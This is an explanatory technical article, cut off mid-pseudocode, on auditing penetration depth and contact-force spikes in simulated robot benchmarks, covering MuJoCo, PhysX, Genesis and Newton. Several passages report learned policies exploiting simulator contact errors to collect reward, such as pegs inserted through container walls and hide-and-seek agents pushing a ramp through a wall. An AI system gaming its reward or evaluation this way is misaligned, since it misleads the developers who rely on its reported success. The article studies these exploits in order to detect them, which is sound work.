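# Auditing Penetration Depth and Contact Force Spikes in Simulated Robot Policy Evaluation

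## Contact, overlap and force in a simulated robot trial

A robot policy is a learned controller, usually a neural network, that turns observations such as camera images and joint angles into the robot's next action. Trials on real hardware require operators, time and sometimes spare parts, so developers commonly test a policy first in a physics simulator, which is software that computes how a robot and the objects around it move and push on one another. A rollout is one complete simulated trial, from reset to success, failure or time-out. A benchmark runs a policy through many rollouts and uses a short script to check whether each one succeeded, for example whether a can is in a basket. The policy's success rate is the share of rollouts that pass this check.

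Such a script checks only where objects ended up, not how they got there. This matters because bodies in a simulator are only shapes with coordinates, and two of them can occupy the same space unless the software computes a force that keeps them apart. A force that comes late or is too weak can let a peg slide into the wall of its hole, and one that is far too large can send a stationary object flying. An audit records penetration depth and contact force during the rollout to check whether the success or failure is genuine. Most of the published evidence comes from arms and grippers, so conclusions about walking robots need more caution.

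### One physics step

A simulator advances in short intervals called physics steps. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five manipulation benchmarks, gives the step as 4 milliseconds in RoboTwin and 2 milliseconds in LIBERO and RoboCasa. The interval between two of the policy's actions, called the control step, spans tens of physics steps. For example, if a policy acts 20 times a second and the physics step is 2 milliseconds, the simulator computes 25 physics steps for every action.

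If a gripper closes on a wooden block with each finger moving at 0.1 metres per second, each finger travels 0.2 mm in a 2 ms step. The *Computation* chapter of the documentation for MuJoCo, a simulator that many robotics groups use, describes the order of work within the step.

Collision detection comes first, comparing the shapes of nearby bodies and listing the contacts between them. Each entry holds a contact point, a contact normal (the direction in which the simulator pushes the two bodies apart, here straight out of the side of the block) and a distance, which is positive while there is a gap and negative once the finger is inside the block. A pair enters the list when its distance falls below a margin that the user sets. With the margin at zero, the finger must already be inside the block, even if only slightly. If the gap is 0.05 mm when a step begins, the finger ends that step 0.15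 mm inside the block, and the contact is listed only in the next step.

The contact solver then computes the force. MuJoCo writes the motion of the whole system as

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

where $M$ holds the inertia, $v$ the joint velocities, $c$ gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, $\tau$ the applied forces (mostly the motors) and $f$ the forces at the contacts and other constraints; $J^{T}$ converts those forces into pushes on the joints. Everything except $f$ and the acceleration $\dot{v}$ follows from the current positions, velocities and motor commands. Finding $f$ is the hard part, since the solver has to settle all contacts together: how hard the left finger pushes on the block changes what the right finger must resist.

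Once $f$ is known, the simulator can compute the acceleration. The integrator uses it to update velocities and positions and advances the simulation time by 2 ms, and then the cycle repeats.

Some overlap may remain at the end of a simulation step, and engines differ in how quickly they remove it. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes overlap over several steps. PhysX, the engine under RoboTwin and NVIDIA's Isaac simulators, pushes overlapping bodies apart within the step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. In both engines, it is normal for a finger to sit slightly inside a block, at a depth that follows from the load and softness settings.

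### Depth, force, impulse and shape

Penetration depth is how far two bodies overlap when they should only touch, measured along the contact normal. Auditors usually give it in millimetres; for the finger above, it was 0.15 mm.

Contact force, in newtons, is how hard the two bodies push on each other. Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-litre bottle of water, and a plausible squeeze for a gripper. Contact impulse, in newton-seconds, is that force summed over time, and it equals the change of momentum the contact causes. A 10 N squeeze lasting one 2 ms step delivers 0.02 newton-seconds. From one finger alone, that impulse would set a free 200-gram block moving at 0.1 metres per second, but with a finger on each side the two impulses cancel and the block stays still.

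All these numbers refer to the collision geometry, the simplified shapes that the simulator uses to compute contact. Its dimensions are ordinary lengths, but they need not match the picture on the screen. MuJoCo draws a mesh as the user supplied it but, for collisions, replaces it with its convex hull, the shape that a film stretched tightly around the object would take. The convex hull of a mug has no hollow, so anyone who wants a spoon to go into the mug has to build the mug from several convex pieces. Because the drawn and collision shapes can differ, a video is weak evidence of penetration. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeVI*, a system in which simulated human figures handle objects, that drawn surfaces can visibly overlap while the collision shapes beneath them are in correct contact.

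### Why optimization finds contact faults

Many policies learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error toward a numerical reward. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained assembly policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm. They write the reward as a function $r: \mathcal{S} \to \mathbb{R}$ from simulated states to numbers. A peg at the bottom of its hole has the same position whether it came in through the opening or through the wall, so the reward is the same unless somebody adds a term for overlap. Tang and colleagues hold that some interpenetration is unavoidable in contact-rich simulators, particularly at real-time speed, and that a learning agent can exploit it. Their training method therefore reduces the reward earned when parts interpenetrate deeply.

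A policy can earn the reward for inserting a peg even when the peg overlaps the container wall. *Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulator that guarantees bodies never intersect, and compares policies trained on the same peg-in-hole task in that simulator and in Bullet, an older engine without the guarantee. The cylindrical peg had a radius of 35 mm and the container an inner radius of 40 mm, leaving a 5 mm gap around a centred peg. The policies were rewarded for downward motion inside the container and received a bonus of 100 to 200 for reaching the target depth, with larger bonuses for reaching it sooner. Neither part of the reward penalized overlap with the walls. In successful trials of the policy trained in Bullet, 95% of the final peg positions were more than 5 mm off centre, and so overlapped the container, compared with none for the policy trained in the intersection-free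 simulator.

Chen and colleagues wrote one of the two simulators. Their test cannot distinguish a policy that learned to press through the wall from one that was just inaccurate and got through because Bullet didn't stop it. The reward counts both as insertions.

In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising machine learning results, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that designers leave many constraints unstated because people respect them anyway, whereas an agent is bound only by the constraints someone has implemented. One example is the hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in MuJoCo in 2020. The hiding team learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The hiders were not rewarded for breaking the contact physics, but they learned to do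 it because removing the ramp helped them win.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's survey monograph *Physical AI* (2026) lists interpenetration, spurious impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. It adds that time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and contact softness determine which of these faults an optimizer can find. An exploit therefore depends on both the policy and the simulator configuration, and a policy that behaves well under one configuration may not under another. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on force-based grasping with robot hands, instead names unrealistic friction as the typical fault. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), policies repeatedly pushed against a cabinet with physically implausible simulated dynamics and succeeded at the task.

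*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks trained to imitate the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Policies trained inside some of these networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by the networks, but in all 80 episodes outside them. The training recordings contained no falls, so the networks almost never predicted one. This supports the idea that policy search exploits whatever simulator errors improve a policy's results, but the study did not examine contact solvers and is not evidence that walking policies benefit from overlap.

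A policy trained purely on human demonstrations has had no chance to search the simulator in this way, so it will probably show fewer exploits. Its developers reintroduce some selection for exploits if they keep whichever version scores best in simulation.

### Three causes of an alarming record

Suppose the log of a rollout shows an overlap of 20 mm, or a force of 300 N. There are three quite different explanations.

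**Solver error** is the overlap and force error that appears in any rollout because the simulator handles contact approximately. Kim and colleagues describe the usual source. The solver refines its answer over a fixed number of iterations, which leaves more error when many fingers touch an object within one step. Bad starting positions produce similar records, which can look severe but have little effect on the results. Zhou and colleagues found objects sunk into the floor or table, by up to 37.7 mm, in 650 of 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO. MuJoCo pushed the objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second, but they came to rest before the policy acted, and the success rate barely changed.

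Simulator error decided the outcome of a RoboTwin rollout in which a policy named LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. PhysX then registered an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, although the two were not touching, and removed it within a single step. The overlap registered in such cases is typically about 2 cm. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot in contact with it, and the benchmark recorded a failure. For the 10-gram can, this jump amounts to an impulse of about 0.22 newton-seconds, or an average force of some 55 N over the 4 ms step, more than 500 times the can's weight. Cans were also ejected in RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which work from exact object positions. Of the 22 demonstrations that failed on this task, 16 contained an ejection.

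That fault was in collision detection rather than the solver, but it also calls for repairing or adjusting the engine. After Zhou and colleagues lowered one numerical threshold in PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts on five container tasks, compared with 89 before.

**Violent contact** is a force that the simulator computes more or less correctly and that would also occur on hardware. *SPECOLA* (2026), which presents a tool for writing formal checks on robot behavior, examined a task in which a robot switches on a stove and puts a moka pot on it. The policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 rollouts. The check required contact force to stay below 280 N, and any force above 140 N to drop back under that level within half a second. The 140 N figure follows ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots working next to people. Fifteen of the 49 successes failed the check, 14 of them by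 pressing too hard for too long, which a real arm could well repeat. The other was a single-step spike above 280 N, and the force value alone isn't enough to tell whether it came from a hard knock or a solver glitch.

Such presses matter on real robots. In experiments with a contact controller, *URF* (2026) found that peak force alone did not explain failures, and that how fast the force built up after first contact also played a critical part in tool damage. A competing controller set off the robot's safety stop after large swings in force.

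Success rates routinely hide violent contact. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were still unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes. Those figures also include disturbed bystander objects and robots touching themselves, and the benchmark assumes the simulated physics is correct, so some of the violations may be solver errors. If violent contact is not a solver error, evaluators should reject the policy as unsafe, however often it succeeds.

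**An exploit** is behavior that succeeds only because the simulator computes contact incorrectly. The ramp pushed through the wall is a clear case. The response is to discard the result, because it is not evidence of what the policy would do with real parts. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), which trained assembly policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot, reports as a consistent lesson that policies which grasp cleanly and insert directly transfer better than ones that exploit simulated contact. This is what one would expect, but it is an observation across a few tasks and not a measured effect.

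Mixing up the causes leads to wrong decisions about a policy. If a developer mistakes a violent press for solver error and softens the contact until the force reading looks acceptable, the policy goes to hardware and breaks something. If a reviewer mistakes the ejection of a can for violent handling, they reject a sound policy for a fault in PhysX. An exploit mistaken for ordinary solver noise stays in the results as a success.

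### The two questions of an audit

An auditor sorts these cases by checking, for each suspicious rollout, whether the real parts could withstand the contact and whether success depended on the simulated parts overlapping.

The two questions can have different answers. A robot that presses a stove button with 200 N may fail on the first question and pass on the second, because the button would have switched on anyway. A peg that sinks gently into a soft wall can show modest forces throughout and still succeed only because of the overlap.

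*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robot tasks, notes that a part lowered gently into a fixture and a part dropped into it can pass the same success check, which is a reason to record force. It also states that force values do not predict damage without thresholds for the specific material, and that they can change with the numerical resolution of the simulation.

Answering the second question requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the contact had been simulated realistically. The answer does not depend on intent. On the five container tasks, 19 of LingBot-VA's successful rollouts contained an ejection or similar artifact. Most of these were on the can task, where a can thrown out of the basket may land back inside. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions with the ejection speed capped, 10 of the 19 failed. The same replays turned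 21 of 40 failures into successes.

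## How much overlap a correctly working simulator leaves

An overlap is suspicious only if it is deeper than a correctly working simulator would leave, and that depth varies widely. Even without any exploit, a block resting on a table in MuJoCo with default settings sinks a few tenths of a millimetre into it, while a fingertip pressing firmly on the same table can sink 2 mm.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for robot hands and the simulators behind them, and traces overlap to three stages of the physics step. A moving body enters its neighbour before any force stops it, a soft contact rests at a depth that depends on its load, and a solver that stops early returns forces that are too small. Each cause has its own simulator setting, and none of the surveyed papers measured which cause matters most in a grasp.

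### Approach speed and step length

Most robot simulators compute contact in terms of velocity. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, rebuilt the main contact solvers in one code base to compare them. They write the rule for two touching bodies as

$$0 \le \lambda_N \;\perp\; (c_N - c_N^*) \ge 0$$

where $\lambda_N$ is the impulse pushing the bodies apart, $c_N$ the speed at which they separate at the end of the step, and $c_N^*$ a target for that speed. The symbol $\perp$ means that at least one of the two quantities must be zero. In other words, the solver applies an impulse only if the bodies would otherwise separate too slowly, and then only as much as it takes to reach the target.

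This rule constrains speed but not position. The finger from the earlier example, closing at 0.1 metres per second, can end a 2 ms step up to 0.2 mm inside the block. With a target of zero, the solver stops it there, and it stays at that depth for as long as it keeps pressing. The overlap this causes is at most about the approach speed times the step length. The Shadow Hand task in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym uses a longer step of 1/120 of a second, in which the same finger travels 0.8 mm, although PhysX divides the step internally and so should leave less overlap.

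Engines remove such overlap by raising the target speed. The usual method, a Baumgarte correction, makes this speed proportional to the current depth, with a factor inversely proportional to the step length. If that factor is 0.2 divided by the step length, each step removes a fifth of the overlap, and the finger's overlap falls from 0.2 mm to 0.16 mm and then to 0.13 mm. A simulator could instead move the bodies back to the surface after every step. Le Lidec and colleagues consider this computationally demanding for robotics because it requires more collision detection.

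### Solvers that stop early

Many engines, including Bullet and PhysX, compute contact forces with a version of projected Gauss-Seidel. This method visits the contacts one at a time, solves for each force while holding the others fixed, and repeats the sweep until the forces settle or it reaches a fixed number of sweeps.

This method fails when masses differ greatly. When Le Lidec and colleagues put a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1-gram cube, the solvers that work contact by contact reached their limit, normally 10,000 sweeps, without converging. The floor has to push up with about 9,810 N, but on the first sweep the floor contact supports only the small cube, which takes 0.01 N. The contact between the cubes then transfers nearly all of that force to the large cube, so the small one is falling again, and on the next sweep the floor adds another 0.01 N. At that rate, 10,000 sweeps starting from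 zero reach about 1% of the required force, and the stack sinks. Methods that treat all contacts together handled the same stack, including a Newton method, the type that MuJoCo uses by default.

Robot tasks have less extreme mass ratios, but the same arithmetic applies. If a 2 kg gripper rests its weight on a 10-gram can, 20 solver sweeps starting from zero force supply only about a tenth of the load. Engines usually start each step from the previous step's forces, so the shortfall should be worst just after a contact forms and shrink while the contact lasts. MuJoCo's developers found that ten sweeps gave results practically indistinguishable from the exact solution for typical robot models, but MuJoCo's *Modeling* chapter warns that the method converges slowly when mass ratios are large.

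Many simultaneous contacts cause a different problem. When several fingers hold one block, infinitely many combinations of finger forces keep it still, and a solver that works contact by contact may pick one in which the fingers strain against each other for no physical reason. Le Lidec and colleagues saw this with a cube on a plane. The friction forces at its four corners pulled against one another while the cube was stuck, but in most of the models they stopped doing so once it slid. Such forces do not change the motion, but they may not match what a force sensor would read, so they also matter when auditing contact forces.

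A grasp combines both difficulties, since a heavy hand holds a light object through many lasting contacts. Abuelsamen cites an early test by Erez and colleagues, who closed a simulated hand around a capsule and measured the longest physics step at which the hand still held it in each of four engines. These steps differed by a factor of 500, from milliseconds down to tens of microseconds. MuJoCo worked with the longest steps, though its own developers ran the test. Walking is easier to simulate because the robot makes and breaks only a few contacts, with ground much heavier than itself. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot on flat ground, the choice of contact model and solver hardly affected how well it tracked its commanded speed, though differences appeared on rough, slippery terrain.

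### The resting depth in MuJoCo

A soft contact model leaves some overlap even when the solver finds the exact solution. The depth at rest equals the load multiplied by the contact compliance, so the choice of compliance determines the depth for a given load. In MuJoCo, a short formula gives this depth.

MuJoCo approximates the motion at a single contact as

$$a_c + d\,(b v + k r) = (1 - d)\,a$$

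All quantities lie along the contact normal and count as positive into the surface. The depth is $r$ and the speed at which it grows is $v$. The acceleration that the body would have without the contact force is $a$, and $a_c$ is the acceleration it actually has. A virtual spring with stiffness $k$ and damping $b$ pushes the bodies apart. The impedance $d$, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly the contact can resist. At rest $a_c$ and $v$ are both zero, which leaves

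$$d\,k\,r = (1-d)\,a$$

Users normally do not enter $k$ directly. They set a time constant in seconds, which controls how quickly the contact resolves an overlap, and a damping ratio, which is 1 for a contact that settles as fast as possible without bouncing. MuJoCo then computes

$$k = \frac{d(r)}{d_\text{width}^2 \cdot \text{timeconst}^2 \cdot \text{dampratio}^2}$$

Here $d(r)$ is the impedance at the current depth and $d_\text{width}$ the value it reaches at a depth that the user specifies. If the impedance is the same at every depth, both equal $d$, and $dk$ reduces to one over $\text{timeconst}^2 \cdot \text{dampratio}^2$. The depth at rest is then

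$$r = a\,(1-d)\cdot \text{timeconst}^2 \cdot \text{dampratio}^2$$

The default time constant is 0.02 seconds and the default damping ratio is 1. The default impedance rises from 0.9 at the surface to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm. For an object resting under gravity, $a$ is 9.81 m/s², and the formula gives a range from 0.39 mm with an impedance of 0.9 to 0.20 mm with 0.95. When the impedance varies with depth, as it does by default, the result is 0.37 mm.

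The formula does not include the object's mass, so a 10 g can and a 10 kg crate sink to the same depth. Depth does depend on the number of contact points, because MuJoCo calculates the softness of each contact as if it carried the whole body. A box standing evenly on four corners therefore sinks to about a quarter of the depth the formula gives, or roughly 0.1 mm.

For a pressing fingertip, $a$ is the pressing force divided by the effective mass. That is the force needed per unit of acceleration of the tip along the contact normal, with the rest of the finger moving along as its joints allow. Take an effective mass of 0.1 kg and a force of 10 N against a fixed surface. Then $a$ is 100 m/s². The tip passes the 1 mm mark, where the impedance has reached 0.95, and comes to rest at 100 × 0.05 × 0.0004 metres, which is 2 mm. Other loads with the same default settings give:

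| Contact | $a$ (m/s²) | Depth at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Object under gravity, one contact point | 9.81 | 0.37 mm |
| Tip with 1 kg effective mass, 10 N | 10 | 0.37 mm |
| Tip with 0.1 kg effective mass, 2 N | 20 | 0.57 mm |
| Tip with 0.1 kg effective mass, 10 N | 100 | 2 mm |
| Tip with 0.1 kg effective mass, 50 N | 500 | 10 mm |

These depths are approximate for a real robot model because MuJoCo estimates the effective mass from the robot's initial pose and averages it over directions. The estimate can be inaccurate for a long arm that has moved far from that pose. The `diagexact` flag makes MuJoCo compute the effective mass exactly.

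A useful depth limit has to grow with the load and take the contact settings into account. With a fixed limit of 1 mm, an auditor would flag the ordinary 10 N press by the light fingertip but pass a peg that stays 0.9 mm inside the wall of its hole with almost no load on it. At default settings, an unloaded contact should lose nearly all of that overlap within about a tenth of a second.

Impacts cause deeper penetration than resting contact. With constant impedance and a damping ratio of 1, the equation of motion above describes a damped spring, and a body that hits at speed $v$ penetrates to a maximum depth of about $v \cdot \text{timeconst}/2.718$ if no other load acts on it. At default settings, this is 0.7 mm for a finger moving at 0.1 metres per second and 7 mm at 1 metre per second. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021)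 measured penetration by tossing a simulated cube with 10 cm sides onto the ground in MuJoCo. At a stiffness close to the default, the maximum depth per toss averaged 12 mm, about thirty times the resting depth. At two softer settings, it averaged 26 and 40 mm.

The same press can leave far less overlap if the user shortens the time constant, because depth grows with its square. By default, the time constant must be at least twice the physics step, so a 2 ms step allows 4 ms. At that setting, a fingertip pressed with 10 N rests less than 0.2 mm deep. In September 2026, MuJoCo added an optional integrator, still under development, that remains stable with even stiffer contacts. Two MuJoCo benchmarks can therefore record depths that differ by a factor of ten for identical behavior.

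### Other engines

PhysX has no equivalent formula. It uses a variant of Gauss-Seidel and lets the user set the numbers of position and velocity iterations separately. Roughly, the position iterations determine how completely it removes overlap, and the velocity iterations determine how accurate the speeds are after contact. If depenetration speed is capped at 1 m/s and the step is 4 ms, PhysX can remove at most 4 mm of overlap per step, so a 20 mm overlap remains in the log for at least five steps. A higher cap clears the overlap sooner but allows faster ejections.

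Like MuJoCo, the robotics simulator Drake replaces the exact contact rules with a convex optimization problem, which is easier to solve but needs some compliance to work. Le Lidec and colleagues judge that Drake sets this compliance in a more physical way. The convex form can also make a sliding contact carry force across a small gap, with no overlap at all. The gap equals the step length times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a 2 ms step, a friction coefficient of 1 and sliding at 0.1 metres per second, it is 0.2 mm. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists this lift-off, along with slow creep, among the artifacts that convex versions can introduce. A contact force logged at a small positive distance in such an engine is therefore not a sign of a fault.

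Dojo solves the hard-contact problem without the convex simplification. It requires the gap at the end of the step to be non-negative, which removes the overlap term that depends on speed and step length. In a test that dropped a model of the Atlas humanoid, the feet stayed above the floor in Dojo at every step length tested, but sank into it by tens of millimetres in MuJoCo.

It is even harder to predict depth from the engine's name with Genesis and Newton. Genesis combines a rigid-body solver with several others for soft materials and fluids. Newton offers a choice of solvers for rigid contact. One wraps MuJoCo Warp, the GPU version of MuJoCo; another, Kamino, solves the contact problem by a different method; and two more correct positions directly. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-learning framework, normally runs on PhysX but already offers Newton with MuJoCo Warp in one of its demonstrations.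 Abuelsamen points out that an experiment described only as "Isaac Lab" may therefore have used either of two contact models with different errors. The resting-depth formula would apply to only one of them, so a depth figure needs to be reported with the solver's name and settings.

In all these engines, the solver can use only the contacts that collision detection provides. Beker and colleagues cite Erleben's comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct contacts in every test case. Contact generation is especially unreliable at sharp edges on meshes.

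### Depths measured in different tests

Direct comparisons of overlap between engines are rare, but *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares its own engine with MuJoCo Warp. ComFree-Sim computes each contact force directly from a formula instead of using repeated sweeps. It predicts where the bodies would go without contact, then applies a spring and damper force against the predicted overlap.

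The researchers stacked five layers of 25 objects each (cubes, cylinders, ellipsoids, capsules and spheres, about 5 cm in size) and dropped them onto a flat box. They ran 1,000 steps of 2 ms, recorded the penetration depth of every detected contact at every step, and reported the mean and standard deviation. Both engines used the same collision detection and time integration, so the difference comes from the contact calculation.

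| Engine | Stiffness setting | Damping setting | Depth (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo Warp | – | – | 1.7 ± 4.9 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3.9 ± 6.9 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.1 | 0.005 | 3.8 ± 5.7 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.3 | 0.001 | 1.6 ± 3.3 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.3 | 0.005 | 1.4 ± 2.5 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.0 ± 2.1 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.9 ± 1.5 |

Higher stiffness reduced the overlap. The paper's text reverses this relationship, but its numbers are clear. The range within ComFree-Sim, from 0.9 to 3.9 mm, is wider than the gap between either end and MuJoCo Warp, so the test does not establish that one engine is inherently more accurate. For MuJoCo Warp, the standard deviation is almost three times the mean. Because overlap cannot be negative, this implies many shallow contacts and a few very deep ones. The test used objects falling in a heap and involved no policy.

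To control a real robot hand as it turned objects between its fingers, the researchers planned its movements in ComFree-Sim with a stiffness setting of 0.1, which had produced the deepest overlaps in the drop test. Averaged over eight tasks, the success rate was 27 percentage points higher than with MuJoCo Warp. The researchers attribute the gain to the planner running more than twice as fast with ComFree-Sim. The simulation was evidently still useful for planning despite the deep overlap, but a planner that corrects itself from camera images many times a second can correct for errors that could distort a simulated benchmark score.

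Comparing the 1.7 mm from this test with the 12 mm for the tossed cube and the tens of millimetres for the falling humanoid would mean very little, even though all three come from versions of MuJoCo. The first figure is an average over all contacts in a pile, including those that had come to rest. The second is the greatest depth in each toss, and the third comes from a heavy robot hitting the floor. Drake's published depths are far smaller than any of these, but its developers calculated them as bounds for a single point mass at rest. Depth depends on load, mass and type of contact, which differ each time. Abuelsamen found no paper that reports the depth for a fingertip loaded by a grasp, the case that matters most for manipulation.

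### The dispute over soft contact

Whether a resting overlap counts as an error depends on what the softness is meant to represent. MuJoCo's developers argue that soft contact can be more realistic than hard contact. Every material gives a little, and engineers usually make the parts of a robot that touch things soft. When a compressed pad pushes an object away, a contact force acts while the surfaces are moving apart, which hard-contact rules forbid. An object resting in a soft surface should also rise slightly when something pushes it sideways, as it does in MuJoCo. On this view, hard and soft models both approximate real contact, and neither is the standard for judging the other.

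Soft contact also has a practical advantage because the recorded motion uniquely determines the force. If a hand pushes on a perfectly rigid wall, nothing moves, so the size of the force cannot be determined from the motion alone.

Le Lidec and colleagues accept compliance if its value is a property of the material. They object that MuJoCo instead derives it from the masses of the bodies to make the equations easier to solve, which they call a "numerical trick" that impairs the simulation. The worked cases above support this. A contact's effective stiffness is its load divided by its depth. With an impedance of 0.9 and the default time constant, this is 25,000 newtons per metre for every kilogram of the resting object, so the same table is a thousand times softer under a 10-gram can than under a 10 kg crate. The added compliance also acts along the surface, where it weakens friction, so an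 object that should stick can slip a little. MuJoCo can suppress this slip with an optional extra pass, which its documentation describes as ad hoc.

Both sides have a stake in this. Le Lidec and colleagues are connected with a competing set of open-source tools, and they tested their own versions of several solvers rather than the original engines. Still, the two positions can be partly reconciled, because MuJoCo's developers defend soft contact as a type of model, while the criticism concerns where the softness comes from. A soft rubber pad might well compress by 2 mm under 10 N and a steel peg would not, but the default settings treat them alike. Parmar and colleagues similarly conclude from their cube experiment that the default is much softer than many real objects, but that simulation can be accurate with properly chosen settings. So an auditor should not take a 2 mm overlap as a realistic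 dent unless somebody has matched the contact settings to the material.

Force readings could still be ambiguous with hard contact. When bodies are perfectly rigid, several sets of forces can be consistent with the same grasp, and the logged set depends on the solver.

### Simulation without intersection

Some simulators rule out overlap. Midas, which Chen and colleagues compared with Bullet on the peg task, searches at each step for the configuration with the lowest total energy. That energy includes a barrier term, which is zero while two surfaces are farther apart than a small threshold and rises steeply as they get closer. Midas also checks each trial movement along its whole path and shortens it before any surfaces would cross, a technique called continuous collision detection. Bodies therefore stop a tiny distance apart instead of overlapping slightly, and the user can set the threshold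 as low as a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

This precision matters for tight fits. Chen and colleagues had a simulated gripper lower beams into a notch 10 mm wide. The gripper inserted beams 5, 9 and 9.9 mm thick in Midas, but only the 5 mm beam in Bullet, because Bullet keeps a fixed 1 mm margin around its shapes. An engine can therefore block a valid insertion in one task and let a peg into the wall in another. When the researchers narrowed the gap around the peg from 5 mm to 1 mm, the policy trained in Midas succeeded in 85 of 100 trials and the one trained in Bullet succeeded in 2.

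Midas needs extra computation because it runs a full Newton optimization at every step, in addition to the path checks. It describes each rigid body with 12 numbers instead of the usual 6, which keeps trial movements straight and the path checks practical. It also works with the exact surface mesh, where other engines use simplified shapes. Chen and colleagues published no run times, so it is hard to say how much slower a benchmark of thousands of rollouts would be.

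Preventing overlap also does not limit force. In another test, the gripper picked up a cup with walls about 2 mm thick. In Bullet, one jaw went through the wall, and the gripper could not let go of the cup afterwards. In Midas, the jaws stayed outside the wall even at ten times the gripping force, and the simulated cup did not break.

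## Measuring penetration depth during a trial

An auditor can get the depth of an overlap in two ways. One is to read the simulator's contact list, which holds the distance the solver used. This takes almost no work. The other is to calculate the depth geometrically from the bodies' recorded poses (their positions and orientations), which takes more work but also covers overlaps missing from the list. The two numbers often differ, and a large difference usually points to a particular fault.

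### What the engines expose

MuJoCo stores contacts in the array `mjData.contact`. Each entry gives the numbers of the two shapes and, in the field `dist`, the distance between them, which is negative when they overlap. The solver ignores some of these contacts, and the field `exclude` gives the reason.

MuJoCo detects contacts before it moves the bodies, so the contact list still describes the old positions when most loggers read it after the step. For the closing finger in the earlier example, the listed depth differs by 0.2 mm from the depth at the new positions. This difference hardly matters in a summary, but an auditor who calculates depth from the new positions could mistake it for a fault.

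In Genesis, `get_contacts()` returns the penetration depth of each contact as `penetration`, along with the normal, position, forces and shape numbers. According to Genesis World's *Rigid collision*, this depth is positive when shapes overlap, the opposite of MuJoCo's convention. When Genesis runs many copies of a scene in parallel, it pads the contact lists to equal length and marks the real entries in `valid_mask`. A logger that ignores this mask includes padding in its averages.

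PhysX also has a depth value for each contact point. NVIDIA's *PxContact* page defines it as `separation`, which is negative for penetration. Isaac Lab's standard contact sensor does not pass it on. Isaac Lab's source code for *contact_sensor_data* lists all the sensor's outputs, which include normal and friction forces, average contact position, and how long a body has been touching something or in the air, but not depth.

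The penetration depth is probably still accessible. In Isaac Lab's source code for *contact_sensor*, the sensor calls `get_contact_data()`, which returns six arrays. The sensor uses three (contact points, counts and starting positions in the list) and leaves the other three unnamed. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Newton Physics Tensor Backend* describes a version of the same interface for the Newton engine and lists the outputs for each contact as force, point, normal and separation. If PhysX uses the same order, the fourth array holds the separation. An auditor can check this by placing two boxes with a known 5 mm overlap, running one step and looking for a value near −0.005 metres.

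Users can call the function themselves through the sensor's `contact_physx_view` property, as a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Relationship between Contact Sensor and 6AF sensor* suggests for finding contact points. They must first enable contact reporting for the bodies, name the objects of interest and reserve enough space for the contacts. Each sensor can check only one body against a list of others, so a two-finger gripper needs two sensors.

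Newton also gives a signed distance, but according to its *Collisions* page, the engine measures it between surfaces that the user may have shifted outward by a margin. If a finger and a block each have a margin of 0.5 mm, a reading of −0.2 mm means the real surfaces are still 0.8 mm apart. The auditor has to add both margins to the reading before checking for overlap.

| Engine | Depth value | Sign for an overlap | Outputs with force but no depth |
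|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | `dist` in `mjData.contact` | negative | `efc_force` |
| PhysX through Isaac Lab | `separation`, probably the fourth array from `get_contact_data()` | negative | `net_forces_w`, `force_matrix_w`, `friction_forces_w` |
| Genesis | `penetration` from `get_contacts()` | positive | `get_links_net_contact_force()`, `ContactForce` sensor |
| Newton | contact distance, after adding the margins back | negative | `force` |

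Isaac Sim's contact sensor does not report penetration depth because its designers modelled it on hardware. NVIDIA's *Contact sensor* page compares it to a single-cell contact pad, and a real pad cannot measure how far two simulated shapes overlap. In Genesis, the `Contact` sensor gives only a touch signal and the `ContactForce` sensor gives only the net force on one part of the robot, according to Genesis World's *Contact and force sensors*. An auditor cannot calculate depth from this force without knowing the contact compliance. Abuelsamen reports, however, that Tactile Genesis, a touch-sensor simulation that works on Genesis geometry, uses penetration depth as its sensor signal.

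### Recomputing depth from poses and meshes

Abuelsamen estimates that calculating penetration depth takes a few lines of code in Warp, NVIDIA's library for GPU programs. The calculation needs only the poses and meshes, so an auditor can run it on any pair of bodies after the rollout.

It relies on the signed distance $\phi_B(x)$, which is the distance from a point $x$ to the nearest point on the surface of body B, with a minus sign if $x$ lies inside B. The auditor spreads sample points $p_i$ over the surface of body A and stores their coordinates in A's own frame. At each physics step, the poses $T_A$ and $T_B$ convert these coordinates into B's frame, and the deepest point gives the depth:

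$$x_i = T_B^{-1}\,T_A\,p_i \qquad\qquad d = \max_i \, \max\bigl(0,\, -\phi_B(x_i)\bigr)$$

In pseudocode:

```
points = sample_surface(mesh_A, spacing)     # once, in A's frame

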